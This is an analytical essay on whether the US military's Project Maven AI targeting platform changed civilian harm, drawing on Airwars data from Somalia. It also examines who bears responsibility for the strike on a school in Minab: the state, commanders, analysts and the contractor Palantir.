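Investigators cannot tell from a single strike whether a platform makes civilian deaths more or less common; they have to compare many strikes. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, attempted this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published with The Intercept on 18 November. It examined the period around December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project.

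Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures. The deaths per 100 strikes below follow from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

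The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap that size would appear around a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

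The civilian death count also depends on how well supported the reports are. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the campaign since 2007, gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths when it counts only better-supported reports of declared or likely US strikes. The two periods in the new comparison alone total 104, so they probably include some weaker reports. The US military confirmed five civilian deaths for the whole campaign, too few to be much use in evaluating Maven.

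#### What else changed in Somalia

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

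The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without it. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and does not claim to prove that Maven increased the harm. He concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reading of the data.

The result is also weak evidence about the platform in use today. In December 2017 Maven was mainly software for labelling drone video, and Palantir had not yet joined the project. Manson reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of video from there. But it is worrying that the military tried out immature software in Somalia partly because, in Manson's words, "the operational risks of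 messing up weren't as high", when the risk to civilians was no lower than elsewhere.

#### The case that AI reduces harm

Palantir replied to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes some US officers and analysts who have a similar hope, and others who argue that technology cannot replace professional judgement.

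The hope that AI will reduce harm from strikes is reasonable. Software that compared every target with recent images and public maps might have saved the children in Minab, and fatigue would not affect its checks after the first 500 targets. But Palantir provided no data with its statement, and no published comparison shows that AI reduced harm per strike. Israel has made a similar claim about Gospel and has not released the figures needed to test it.

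Better detection can also make harm more likely. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Manson's book, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, people misjudged who was in the vehicle that Maven had correctly detected. The attack might not have happened if the software had missed the vehicle too.

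A proper test would compare strikes made with and without AI under the same rules of engagement. The Iran campaign offers little chance to do this because Maven supported almost all of its roughly 13,500 strikes, according to Hudson in Foreign Policy in Focus. The military could instead introduce a new function, such as the check for stale intelligence, at some headquarters before others and compare how many dangerous errors each headquarters caught. It would also need to record which software contributed to each strike.

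### Who is responsible

#### The state

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no single person is to blame. The United States therefore cannot escape responsibility for Minab by blaming a contractor's software or an agency that failed to update a file. Commanders may never have seen the 2019 note, but a US analyst wrote it and a US system held it, so the state is responsible for the failure to pass it on.

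In practice this responsibility depends heavily on the state admitting what happened. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the UN mission cannot punish anyone. Families cannot easily seek compensation for a strike the government has not acknowledged.

The state also has to know when it used AI, as Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, points out in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. In one case, a Central Command spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that an investigation of a strike on 2 February 2024 found no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. Such answers would be more persuasive if the Pentagon published the records behind them.

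#### The commander

Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, and using a platform does not transfer that duty to its supplier. A commander who receives only a finished target nomination cannot question the intelligence behind it. Dorsey argues that commanders should have access to that intelligence so that they can question it directly.

Criminal guilt, by contrast, depends on what a particular person knew or chose to ignore. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for some war crimes. An officer who trusted a well-run process may have made a mistake without committing a crime. The officials who set the timetable also deserve scrutiny. If they demanded 1,000 targets in a day without asking how staff would verify them, they helped limit how much verification was feasible.

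#### The analyst and the owners of the data

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 appears to have done more than most. It remains unclear whether anyone had a duty to read the note and correct the main record. A database needs a named owner who must respond to each correction by a deadline, and the person who sent the correction should be able to see what was done. Otherwise, an analyst can report a mistake and reasonably believe that nothing more is needed.

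The later reviewers also had duties, but it would be unfair to judge them without knowing how much time they had and what was on their screens.

#### The supplier

Palantir, like a company that prints maps from government surveys, should not have to answer for every error in the data it receives. It should answer for how its product presents the data, for warnings that do not work as promised, and for misleading claims about what the software checks. Its published statement covers the data but gives little information about these three subjects. US courts have often dismissed lawsuits against contractors over harm in combat, so the buyer's contract may be the only practical way to hold a supplier to account.

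#### Where responsibility can fall through

In the Minab case, the analyst could cite the note, the reviewer could cite a screen that showed no warning, Palantir could cite its contract, and the commander could cite the staff's approval of the target. All of them might be telling the truth, yet nobody would have had the specific job of confirming that the building matched its description in the file.

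Before a war, a military can assign someone to check how the buildings on a target list are being used. For each building, one named person should certify its current use, stating the evidence and the date to which the certification applies. That person needs enough time to do this properly, or the arrangement will only provide someone to blame for a wrongful strike.

The investigation also needs to be independent. Cooper ordered the Minab inquiry although his own command had carried out the strike. The Pentagon later improved on this by raising the inquiry to a higher level, but Hegseth's advisers then influenced when the public would see the result. An inspector general with a legal duty to publish at least a summary would have less reason to wait for an election.

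Hudson suggests borrowing the error budget from software companies. When a service fails more often than an agreed limit, its engineers stop releasing new features until they understand the problem. The Pentagon had no comparable public rule for Maven. Nine days after the school strike, with the causes still under investigation, Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record. Central Command could have suspended strikes on buildings whose use nobody had confirmed for several years, except against an immediate threat, until analysts had rechecked each one. That would not have required switching off the whole platform, which could have endangered US forces and perhaps civilians in the middle of a war.
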